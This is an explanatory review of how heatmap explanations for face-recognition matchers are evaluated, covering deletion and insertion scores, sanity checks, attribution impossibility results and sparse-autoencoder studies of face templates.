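In a supplement, Williford and colleagues looked at heatmaps of unaltered photographs. EBP marked the eyes and nose regardless of the non-mate, and contrastive EBP sometimes marked the background. The maps also changed with the pose, the non-mate and the matcher. The researchers found no evidence that modern matchers use scars, moles or blemishes, which trained examiners do use. If matchers don't, an examiner who finds a matching scar has evidence the matcher did not use. But the finding rests on the heatmaps, and a method that has trouble separating eyebrows from eyes might well miss a mole, since the game did not test anything that small.

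### Deleting and inserting pixels

Repainting thousands of faces takes a lot of work, so later papers mostly use two easier tests that don't need a known answer. "Deletion" removes pixels from an image in order, from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap. If the heatmap is good, the matcher should soon fail. "Insertion" adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and the matcher should soon succeed.

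The deletion and insertion tests come from image classification, where they track the probability of a class. Lu and Ebrahimi adapted them to faces by measuring the share of pixels that had to be removed or added before the match score reached the threshold. In the first CorrRISE paper, Lu and colleagues instead measured the matcher's accuracy on a whole dataset after each step. Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage of pixels changed. A good heatmap gives a low score for deletion and a high score for insertion.

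Here is an invented example with matching pairs only, so that accuracy is the share of pairs that the matcher still accepts:

| Pixels deleted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good heatmap | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Poor heatmap | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 48% |

The first CorrRISE paper used only matching pairs. The extended version tests similarity maps on matching pairs and dissimilarity maps on non-matching pairs. Its results below, in percent, are for ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of photographs that is easy for modern matchers. MinPlus is an averaged map of the kind Mery and Morris preferred.

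| Method | Similarity: deletion | Similarity: insertion | Dissimilarity: deletion | Dissimilarity: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.00 | 68.90 | – | – |
| RISE | 34.46 | 82.82 | – | – |
| MinPlus | 29.74 | 83.49 | – | – |
| xSSAB | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |

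CorrRISE has the best similarity maps, although it beats xFace on insertion by only 0.02 points. Its dissimilarity maps are the worst of the four on both tests, and also on two harder datasets with varied poses and ages. On these numbers, FGGB would be a better choice for an officer who wants to know why a border gate stayed closed.

I am cautious about the dissimilarity scores, however. Deleting pixels from a non-matching pair can lower accuracy only by causing false matches. CorrRISE masks one image at a time to avoid such errors, but the published test appears to delete pixels from both images. If it does, a low deletion score may arise partly because the matcher gives two faces with many missing pixels a high similarity score, whether or not the heatmap marked the places where they differ.

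Lu and colleagues also devised a version of the test for searches, which measures how often the right person still ranks first after pixels are removed from the probe. CorrRISE scored 14.30% on deletion, FGGB 14.67%, xSSAB 14.95% and xFace 15.16%. To save time, the test averages the probe's heatmaps over the top candidates. But a reviewer would see a separate map for each candidate, and the test does not check whether any of those maps is right.

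The same method can also get quite different scores in different papers from the same group. When Lu and colleagues introduced FGGB, it beat CorrRISE on LFW deletion by 24.18% to 24.51%. In the extended CorrRISE paper, CorrRISE won by 23.37% to 25.67%. The deletion score of xFace was 35.21% in the first CorrRISE paper and 25.54% in the extended one. Some settings changed in between, but the papers do not isolate the cause. With swings of this size, a lead of a point or two means little. (The FGGB paper also claims the best deletion scores on all three of its datasets, but its own table has CorrRISE slightly ahead on the one with varied poses, by 20.01% to 20.25%.)

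### Sunglasses, profiles and distant cameras

The newest of these scores come from Zhang and Günther, who tested FAME and competing methods on images with one known difficulty at a time: sunglasses or scarves, faces in profile, and indoor surveillance cameras at three distances. They changed pixels only in the probe, which avoids the problem of two masked faces. They scored similarity maps but not dissimilarity maps. The table gives the deletion score and then the insertion score, in percent, for the largest of their three matchers.

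| Images | FAME | CorrRISE | FGGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 56.12 / 92.07 | 58.39 / 91.24 | 58.09 / 83.71 |
| Scarf | 55.13 / 93.43 | 55.52 / 93.43 | 58.17 / 86.61 |
| Frontal against frontal | 65.70 / 96.71 | 86.46 / 96.81 | 69.10 / 91.39 |
| Frontal against profile | 55.82 / 96.24 | 56.31 / 96.07 | 58.66 / 90.85 |
| Surveillance, close | 58.10 / 88.22 | 58.59 / 86.78 | 59.59 / 83.17 |
| Surveillance, medium | 57.19 / 82.02 | 57.35 / 80.35 | 58.49 / 75.58 |
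| Surveillance, far | 52.73 / 60.15 | 51.38 / 58.79 | 52.17 / 57.91 |

These numbers are not comparable with those in the earlier table. None falls below 50%, presumably because half of the pairs are non-matching and a matcher that rejects every pair still gets those right.

FAME usually comes first, though often by less than a point. The test is least informative on the far surveillance images, which are probably the closest to the shop camera's still of the thief. Insertion scores on those images are around 60% or below for every method, which suggests that the matcher has little accuracy to lose or regain. FAME also has a worse deletion score on them than the other two methods. The evidence for the heatmaps is therefore weakest on the poorest images, although an investigator may have no better image to work with.

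Some of the results are strange. CorrRISE's deletion score on ordinary frontal pairs is 86.46%, so removing the pixels it ranked highest did little damage, yet it does well on the harder profile pairs. Every method scores close to 50% on both tests for faces from the same set without sunglasses or scarves, which should be easy. Zhang and Günther do not explain this, and I would ignore those scores until someone does.

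Zhang and Günther criticise Grad-CAM because its enlarged maps can colour the wrong place. Yet with the largest matcher, the version they tested, which weighs each cell of the feature grid separately, beat FGGB on insertion under every condition in the table. On frontal against profile images, for example, it scored 94.36%, against FGGB's 90.85%. Either the misplaced cells matter less than Zhang and Günther suggest, or the test doesn't lower a map's score much for pointing to the wrong place.

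Which method scores better can depend on the part of the curve being compared. On the profile images, accuracy at first rose slightly faster with the pixels chosen by CorrRISE, but FAME overtook it as more were added and had the better total area under the curve. CorrRISE still did slightly better on the brightest spots, which are what a reviewer mostly looks at.

### How much better than chance?

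A deletion score of 25% means little without knowing what a random heatmap would score. The CorrRISE, FGGB and FAME tables don't include a random baseline, but Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) report one in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*. They recorded the match score after each step, instead of the accuracy, and used only matching pairs. In their tests with ArcFace on LFW, a random ranking of the pixels scored 0.658 on both deletion and insertion.

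xFace was clearly better than that, with 0.282 on deletion and 0.787 on insertion. xSSAB gave a mixed result. Its deletion score of 0.481 beat chance comfortably, but its insertion score was 0.660, almost the same as a random map's. On frontal and profile pairs it scored 0.588 on insertion, slightly below the random map's 0.601. So removing the pixels that xSSAB ranks highest hurts the match, but those pixels do not rebuild it any faster than random ones. One possible reason is that a random scatter of pixels soon shows a coarse version of the whole face, which makes it a stronger opponent than it sounds.

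Ozturk and colleagues also found that xFace scored no better than chance on some individual pairs. An agency therefore couldn't rely on xFace's good average when judging the heatmap for a suspect's pair, and couldn't tell by looking at the heatmap whether it was one of the failures. It would have to run the test on that pair, with random maps for comparison.

The paper also proposes matchers that produce their own maps. On LFW, one of them, RRFNet-28, scored 0.199 on deletion and 0.822 on insertion. Those scores are better than xFace's, but they come from a different matcher, so the comparison doesn't measure only the quality of the maps.

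A more basic check is whether a heatmap depends on the matcher at all. Lu and colleagues ran CorrRISE on a network with random weights and got meaningless maps, so CorrRISE doesn't simply highlight the centre of every face. However, they showed example maps without scoring them, and passing this check doesn't prove that the maps are correct for a working matcher.

### Masks as judges of masks

Deletion and insertion share a weakness with the methods that cover parts of the face. Matchers are not trained on faces with half of the pixels blacked out, so when a score drops after deletion, the matcher may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to the black shape. Zhang and Günther say that for image networks in general, black squares add sharp edges that a network may treat as features, and that blurring instead may not remove the information, because modern networks handle blur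 well.

If the heatmap for the two bearded men marks the beard, the deletion test blacks it out, replacing a dark beard with another dark shape. The score might barely change even if the match depended on the beard, in which case a faithful heatmap would do badly on the test.

The problem extends beyond faces. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls it a fundamental limitation of tests that alter the input, and adds that different tests often rank different methods best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the deleted pieces and what replaces them among the choices that can affect the result. In the face tests, half of the curve covers images missing more than half of their pixels, which makes the problem worse. The inpainting game is less affected because it swaps in plausible skin and features, though a half-swapped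 nose still looks odd.

The deletion test is also somewhat circular when applied to CorrRISE. CorrRISE makes its map by blacking out parts of a face, and the test evaluates the map by blacking out the parts it marked. A good result shows that the map predicts how the matcher responds to black masks, which a useless map would fail to do. But the matcher may have used something else when it compared the two intact photographs.

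This could give covering methods an unfair advantage over gradient methods, but the results only partly support that idea. CorrRISE and xFace lead on insertion in the LFW table, but LIME, which also alters the image, does much worse than FGGB on deletion (35.71% against 25.67%). On dissimilarity maps, the gradient methods have far better deletion scores than the covering methods. Any advantage is smaller than the differences between individual methods.

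Gradient maps consist of scattered points, and Lu and colleagues noticed that such maps often did well on one of the two tests, deletion and insertion, and poorly on the other. In the FGGB paper they therefore applied the same blur to every heatmap before scoring it. They say this guarantees a fair comparison, but I am not convinced. Both tests use only the heatmap's ranking of the pixels, and blurring changes that ranking. For example, a thin bright line along an eyelid becomes a patch that covers the eye. Blurring could therefore raise the scores of methods with sparse maps, such as FGGB, more than those of methods whose maps are already smooth.

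More importantly for a reviewer, the score then applies only to the blurred map. If an agency's software displays the sharp version or uses a different blur, nobody has tested the map it shows.

### False matches

Huber and colleagues argue that it is usually more interesting to know why a system made a wrong decision than a right one. Their benchmark, Patch-LFW, creates errors artificially. They started from LFW because matchers make almost no mistakes on it, so nearly all the errors would come from their own changes. They caused false non-matches by pasting pieces of a stranger's face into one image of each matching pair, and false matches by pasting pieces of one face onto the other in each non-matching pair. Each altered image received 27 patches of 16 by 16 pixels at random positions, which would cover 55% of the crop if none overlapped.

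The test then uses the heatmap to choose which pixels to restore to their original values. If the matcher accepts the patched pair, the test restores pixels where the map shows the most similarity. If the matcher rejects the pair, the test restores those where the map shows the least. It restores 5% of the pixels at a time and measures the error rates after each step. Restoring a pixel that was never altered has no effect, so the errors disappear quickly only if the map correctly locates the patches. Huber and colleagues claim that xSSAB offers a better trade-off between speed and quality than its rivals, which is a more modest claim than having the most accurate maps.

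Patch-LFW is useful because the correct explanation for a false match is known, and it replaces pixels with real ones instead of black. But its false matches are very different from those in an investigation. A pasted patch is an exact copy with hard edges, whereas photos of two men who happen to look alike contain no copied region. A method could therefore find pasted patches reliably but still fail to explain why two similar faces matched.

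The evidence on real false matches is mostly example heatmaps. Lu and colleagues showed two cases in which the matcher confused very similar people. CorrRISE marked the nose and mouth as similar and found no significant dissimilar region. This explanation is believable, but they didn't report covering the nose and mouth to see whether the false matches went away.

Ozturk and colleagues came closer to doing this. On a dataset with large differences in facial hair, they took pairs of different people and blurred the regions that their own matcher's maps ranked highest, typically the eyes and nose. The scores fell sharply, but blurring those regions had a similar effect on pairs of the same person. The experiment therefore shows that the eyes and nose matter to this matcher in general, but not why it confused two particular people. Showing that would also require blurring an equally large region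 elsewhere on the same faces and finding that the false match remained.

### Demographic groups and other biometrics

Lu and colleagues write that CorrRISE shows no significant bias across demographic groups, but they support this only with example heatmaps of people of various genders, ethnicities and ages, not with measurements. Deletion and insertion scores for each group would begin to test this, but the CorrRISE, FGGB and FAME papers don't report any. Results from the inpainting game are broken down by facial region, not by demographic group. Matchers' error rates do differ between groups, and if heatmaps were less faithful for a group with more false matches, they would be less reliable for the people most likely to need them.

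The scores from the tests above are evidence about faces only, because none of the tests used fingerprints, irises, voices or spoof detectors, which try to tell a live person from a photograph, a mask or a recording. Neto and colleagues describe how automated fingerprint recognition began by copying how human examiners compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and has since moved to deep networks, as iris recognition has. A proper test of a fingerprint heatmap would alter a minutia, leave the rest of the print alone and measure the change in the matcher's score. Checking whether the heatmap marks the minutiae is not a valid test, because the network may rely on the texture between them even when the map looks convincing to an examiner.

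Spoof detectors should be easier to test than matchers. They classify a single input as real or fake, so the original deletion and insertion tests for classifiers would apply without a second image. The problem of unnatural inputs would probably be worse, though, because a spoof detector is designed to detect signs of tampering, and the black patches used in these tests are such signs.

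## Why can a convincing heatmap be wrong?

Imagine a matcher that responds only to the eyes and the mouth. It scores the thief's still against the custody photograph at 0.6 if the eyes, the mouth or both are visible in the still, and at 0 if neither is. Here are three ways to calculate how much each region contributed to the match:

| Calculation | Eyes | Mouth | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
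| Hide one region and leave the other | 0 | 0 | Does the match need this region? |
| Show one region alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | Is this region enough for a match? |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | What is this region's share of the score? |

The first two rows work like Mery and Morris's removal and aggregation maps. They disagree here, as they did with the two eyebrows, because either region can substitute for the other. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a region adds over every order in which the regions could appear. The eyes add 0.6 if they appear first and nothing if the mouth is already visible, so their Shapley value is 0.3.

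All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a heatmap is rarely labelled with what it measures. On a map made by hiding regions, both regions would be dark, and a reviewer might conclude that the matcher used something else. A reviewer with the Shapley map might expect sunglasses to lower the score by 0.3, when they wouldn't lower it at all. Hiding or showing one region of this pair changes the score by either 0.6 or nothing.

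Faces contain a lot of redundancy, since the two eyes, for example, carry much of the same information. Suppose a vendor trains the same matcher twice, and the two versions are equally accurate, but one relies slightly more on the left eye and the other on the right. A ranking of facial regions that is faithful to each version must rank the left eye higher for one and the right eye higher for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must rank one eye above the other, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves the general result for collinear features, which rise and fall together. Its detailed results concern tree-based models and Lasso, a form of regression that can give all the weight to one of two near-duplicate features. Nobody has measured the effect on a matcher, but after a software update, the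 brightest spot on the heatmap for an old case could move from one eye to the other while the score hardly changed.

### Does the map depend on the network?

Redundancy makes a correctly calculated heatmap easy to misread, but a worse fault is a heatmap that has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that can detect this without knowing the right explanation. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and remade the heatmap at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

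Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative values as they pass back through the network. Its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without using a network.

Two other methods still showed the outline of a bird in a photograph after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, and "gradient × input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The signs of the values no longer had any relation to the original map, but a person looking at the new map would have noticed little wrong. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text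 classification*, traced the effect to the multiplication, which copies the structure of the image into the map.

These networks classified objects, digits and clothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to software that locates objects and identified one detector whose maps failed. The evidence for face matchers is more limited and includes example maps that Lu and colleagues made with CorrRISE on a random network.

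Later papers disputed how much a failure proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit image contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their maps should then look alike. They designed tasks in which the right map was known and a random network could not produce it. In one task, each image showed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from another, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first group. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it marked the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. An aligned face crop resembles the digit images, since one centred object fills the frame. If a face heatmap looks similar for trained and random networks, the crop may therefore be as much the cause as a fault in the method.

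In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a method scores well on the check if its maps before and after randomisation have little in common, and proved that maps of pure noise therefore score extremely well. They also showed that some similarity is legitimate. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, changing the upper layers cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet, which has shortcuts around its layers, much of the output survived. The ResNet-101 matcher in the inpainting game belongs to the same family of networks.

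Binder and colleagues then covered parts of images with blurred patches and compared the effect with the heatmaps. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient in this test, even though only the plain gradient had passed the sanity check. Neither paper defends maps that ignore the network, but the check is too crude to rank methods, and a method can pass it without producing good heatmaps.

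### The watermark experiment

In 2019, a heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) marked a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The network had learned to use the watermark as a clue, and the case became a prominent example of what heatmaps can reveal. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether LRP would have marked the watermark even if the network had not used it.

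Researchers trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. In the first group's training data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue. In the second group's, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, so it was useless as a clue. The third group trained without watermarks. The first group learned to rely on the watermark. The chance that these networks rated a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue.

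A map of what a network had learned should mark the watermark much more strongly if the watermark was a clue in training than if it was useless. None of the five methods tested did so. For every group of networks, the methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the importance of an average pixel when the watermark was present, and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while its usefulness in training explained 2% or 3%.

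Some of these maps may still be faithful in a narrow sense. The third group's maps marked the watermark most strongly, and the watermark did disturb those networks, whose performance fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the photographs where most dogs had one. The second group performed equally well with and without watermarks, but its networks may still have had to process the watermark to discount it. The maps might then correctly describe part of the computation without showing whether the network treated the watermark as evidence, which is what an investigator would want to know about a beard.

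A more damaging result came from the last part of the experiment, in which Clark and colleagues stored the same images with the numbers reversed, so that high values meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well. But the change in storage reversed the explanations from Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and one version of LRP, which now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent.

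The formulas for xSSAB, FGGB and FAME do not multiply by pixel values, so this reversal probably doesn't affect them, but sharp edges might. LRP's other version and a method called deconvolution kept marking the watermark after the reversal, which suggests they respond to outlines. The eyes, eyebrows and nostrils have some of the strongest outlines on a face, so a method that followed outlines would mark the features an examiner expects to see. Clark and colleagues tested only classifiers, and it is an open question whether face heatmaps behave like this.

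### When the scores and the methods disagree

Faithfulness scores such as deletion and insertion are used to check heatmaps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the scores themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used a network that sorts photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, and compared four heatmap methods and an edge detector. For each map, they removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant. Removing the least relevant pixels first is like running the insertion test backwards, because the most relevant pixels remain.

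Changing the order of removal reversed the ranking. Gradient × input came first when the most relevant pixels were replaced first with the average colour, but last when the least relevant were replaced first. In the second test, an edge detector, which does not use the network at all, ranked in the top two, above methods designed to explain the network. The ranking also depended on the replacement colour, and a different method came first when random colours were used.

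For casework, Tomsett and colleagues' results on individual images are more important than the averages. They calculated Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image and 0 if the order is random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked consistently low on that measure. The method with the best average was therefore often not the best for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one small network show only that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Ozturk and colleagues saw a similar gap between average and individual results with a real matcher, where xFace did no better than chance on some pairs of faces.

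Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% reported disagreements between explanations in their daily work. The paper calls for principled metrics for identifying reliable explanations, but Tomsett's results suggest that such metrics may disagree too.

Explanation methods that agree on a region can all be wrong, because they may share a fault. In the cat and dog experiment, all five marked a watermark that was useless as a clue. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, as the example of the eyes and mouth shows. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, which lets a developer adjust the amount of disagreement. A police force using this approach would have a different matcher with heatmaps that agreed more,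 but no evidence that any of those heatmaps was right.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Now compare the matcher from the start of this section with a second one. The second matcher adds 0.3 to the score if the eyes are visible and 0.3 if the mouth is visible:

| Visible in the still | First matcher | Second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| eyes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| mouth | 0.6 | 0.3 |
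| both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values (eyes, mouth) | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The two Shapley maps are identical. If the thief puts on sunglasses, the first matcher still scores the pair at 0.6, while the second matcher's score drops to 0.3, below a threshold of 0.40. Someone who has only the map can only guess whether the pair would still match.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for some baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. Inferring a model's behaviour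 from such an explanation can be no better than random guessing if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to random in experiments on images, but they did not test a matcher.

The theorems prove that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every face. An examiner who already knew that a matcher adds up the contributions of its regions, as the second matcher does, could use the Shapley map to predict the effect of sunglasses exactly. The proof also doesn't apply to CorrRISE, because its correlations don't add up to the score. But as the two-region face showed, those correlations don't predict how far the score would fall.

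### Why face maps so often look sensible

Most heatmaps of face matches mark the eyes, the nose or the area between them, which looks reasonable. In the supplement to the inpainting game, Williford and colleagues compared probes of the same people with a common set of 8,000 non-mates. The maps mainly marked the nose and mouth for faces seen from the front and the eyes for turned heads. One caption describes the marked features as inconsistent from probe to probe, while another calls maps made in the same way remarkably consistent. Even experts can apparently form opposite impressions of such maps.

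A heatmap that highlights the eyes and nose may well be faithful, since the matcher may rely on those regions for nearly everyone. But the same map would then be just as accurate for two strangers, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from it about why these two photographs matched. Any difference from the matcher's usual map would be informative, but a single map doesn't show it.

In *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) tried to make face maps more specific by dividing the face into 13 named areas. They blacked out the same area in both photographs, measured the change in the similarity score, and coloured the area orange for similar or purple for dissimilar. Some areas were purple even when both photographs showed the same person, and some were orange when they showed different people.

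Doh and colleagues then pasted a patch from one photograph into the other. The patched area usually turned from dissimilar to similar and the score rose, as it should. But other areas changed colour too, including an unedited eye and cheek. They suggest that some patches overlapped neighbouring areas, and that networks process faces as a whole, so changing one part affects how they process the rest.

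Redundancy is a simpler explanation. Suppose that only the eyes match at first, so hiding them lowers the score from 0.6 to 0. If someone then pastes in a matching mouth, the first matcher still gives 0.6 with the eyes hidden, so the eyes' credit falls from 0.6 to 0 even though their pixels have not changed. The colour scale adds to the effect. Doh and colleagues divide each positive contribution by the sum of all positive contributions, so a stronger mouth makes the eyes paler. Each colour on such a map therefore depends on the whole pair of faces, and a reviewer should not read a purple cheek as a finding about the cheek alone.

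A sensible appearance is no protection against tampering either, because explanations can be altered while decisions stay the same.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which part of the image the matcher used, not what it used there. If the nose is bright, the matcher may have used its shape, its skin texture, the shadow underneath it or the blocky pattern left by image compression. These have very different value as evidence, because a person's nose keeps its shape from place to place, while the shadow depends on the lighting. If an image from a shop and a custody photograph were both taken under a strong ceiling light, two strangers could have similar shadows under their noses, and the heatmap would highlight the nose just as it would for a real resemblance.

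An experiment can separate these possibilities by changing only one property, for instance by relighting the face without changing its shape. Huber and Damer's frequency bands partly separate them by distinguishing broad shading from fine texture, but they cover the whole image and don't show location.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether heatmap methods could identify a property instead of a place, and found them no more reliable at this. They split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured the share of importance that went to lightness. Some of their networks learned from pictures in which half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. These networks depended so heavily on lightness that their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it was no longer a clue. Maps that reflected this dependence would have given lightness more importance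 for these networks than for others, but the maps did not. For four of the five methods, lightness's share rose and fell with the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned.

### Asking a narrower question

Defenders of explanation methods can accept nearly all of this. Their best reply is that "What mattered?" is too vague to have a single answer, and that a precise question can have a reliable one. Bilodeau and colleagues make this point themselves. Once someone defines the task, simply running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can work better than many complex heatmap methods. Yona and Greenfeld similarly suggest choosing a method for a particular task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether. (The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would stop explaining black boxes in serious decisions and use interpretable models, which is a different kind of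 answer.)

Suppose we ask whether the first matcher would still match the pair without the eyes. We hide the eyes and get a score of 0.6, so it would. To find out whether the match needs at least one of the two regions, we also have to hide both at once. Eight face regions, as in the inpainting game, give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of hidden and visible regions. Scoring them all takes fewer runs than the 2,000 that the later version of CorrRISE uses for one pair. The resulting table would answer all three questions from the start of this section and reveal any redundancy among the eight regions.

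The choice of what replaces a hidden region still matters. Doh and colleagues found that black and white masks gave nearly the same maps and random noise gave slightly different ones, but they looked at only a few examples. In Tomsett's experiment, the replacement changed the ranking of the methods. For the two bearded men, a careful analyst would therefore replace the beard in several ways, perhaps with a blur, a neutral colour and realistic shaved skin. If the score falls from 0.46 to between 0.31 and 0.35 each time, the match depends on the beard under every change the analyst tried. If the score is 0.33 with the blur and 0.45 with shaved skin, the answer depends on the replacement, and the analyst should report both scores.

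The answer applies to this version of the matcher and these two photographs.

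## What has been found inside face recognition networks?

Because a heatmap shows only where in an image the matcher got its information, researchers have also looked for facial traits in the template. They have found directions for beards, baldness and baseball caps, and they can strengthen a trait by moving a template along its direction. But no published work appears to have used these directions to show why a matcher confused two particular people.

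### From single units to directions

Researchers call the template's 512 numbers units or neurons. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) examined the 512 neurons in the top hidden layer of a network called DeepID2+. Each neuron was active on about half of all faces, but some were almost always active for George Bush and others almost never. For some people and attributes, the best single neuron was enough to identify the matching photographs with about 97% accuracy.

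In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues studied a later network and concluded that single units have no such meaning. They deleted units at random and checked how well the rest could distinguish 3,531 people. With 16 of the 512 units left, a matching pair still scored higher than a non-matching pair about 95% of the time. With two units, the figure was 72%, and it made little difference which ones they kept.

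Every unit carried information about identity, mixed with other information. Gender explained less than 0.5% of the variation in an average unit, but all 512 units together predicted gender correctly for 91.1% of images and the angle of the head to within about seven degrees. When Parde and colleagues described the same templates using the directions in which templates vary most as new axes, identity, gender and viewpoint largely separated.

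The match score helps explain this, because it depends only on the angle between two templates. If a developer rotated every template in the same way, all 512 numbers in each template would change, but every score would stay the same. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to represent beards, or anything else, with one particular unit. DeepID2+ may have been a partial exception, because each of its units switched off completely for about half of the faces, which gives individual units some meaning.

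Attribute studies avoid the problem by using the whole template. In *Beyond Identity* (2020), a classifier predicted up to 74 of 113 attributes from templates. Age, hairstyles, beards and accessories were especially easy to predict, even though they are not supposed to affect matching. The templates of our two bearded men therefore probably record their beards, but this does not show that the beards raised the score.

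Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, compared the information a network records about a face with the information it uses to identify the person. They trained a small network to recognise 2,000 computer-generated people, then randomly varied the shape and surface texture of two of the faces. The last hidden layer responded to many of these variations, but only some of them affected the network's answer. Texture mattered far more than shape. Changes to texture lowered accuracy by about 55%, but the network still recognised the two people 97% and 94% of the time when extreme changes to shape made their faces grotesque. This network chose from a fixed list of people, so the result may not hold for a matcher, but it shows that a trait can be present in a layer without affecting the decision.

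### Training a sparse autoencoder

An attribute classifier finds only the traits that someone labelled in advance, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for directions without labels. The method assumes that a template can record more traits than it has numbers, provided that each trait has its own direction and only a few traits apply to any one face.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard equations, which work for templates as well as for text. An encoder turns the template x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the template:

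z = σ(W₁x + c₁)

x̂ = W₂z + c₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that the autoencoder learns, c₁ and c₂ are constant offsets, and σ is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the template space, and together they form the dictionary. If feature 3,756 stands for infants, column 3,756 is the direction that the decoder adds to a template when the face looks like an infant's.

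Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first part measures how much the rebuilt template differs from the original, and the second penalizes descriptions that use many features or strong ones. λ sets the balance between them. The penalty also makes the strengths too small, so a newer design called TopK drops it and instead sets all but the k strongest features to zero.

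This training rewards short, accurate descriptions and uses no labels for traits such as beards or glasses. Researchers hope that the resulting features are traits a person would recognise, but someone still has to look at each feature and decide whether to name it.

### FaceMINT: naming features by hand

Rot and Grm (2024) applied gated sparse autoencoders to face templates in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Rot, Jutreša and colleagues then built a software library for this method, described in *FaceMINT* (published online in 2025). They trained several types of autoencoder on templates from two matchers, AdaFace and SwinFace. The templates came from Glint360K, a public set of about 17 million photographs. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, 128 times the number of values in a template.

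The team could not inspect every feature, so they sampled 200 from each autoencoder. They chose features that responded to between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 photographs, and rejected any that responded to only one person. Two examiners then independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most strongly. A feature received a name only if both examiners saw the same pattern.

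Relatively few features had an obvious meaning, and the paper presents 16 of them, eight for each matcher. Most features that responded to more than a tenth of the photographs showed no visible pattern, and many of the rarest responded to too few photographs to judge.

The team also showed the strongest photographs for each named feature to 89 people, nine of them biometrics experts, and asked them to describe what the photographs had in common. The table shows how many people's descriptions matched the team's name for the feature.

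| Feature | Matcher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | AdaFace | 98.9% |
| Infants | AdaFace | 97.7% |
| Older men, beards | AdaFace | 97.7% |
| Bald white men | AdaFace | 97.7% |
| Young male Asians | AdaFace | 95.5% |
| Mouth obstructed | SwinFace | 95.5% |
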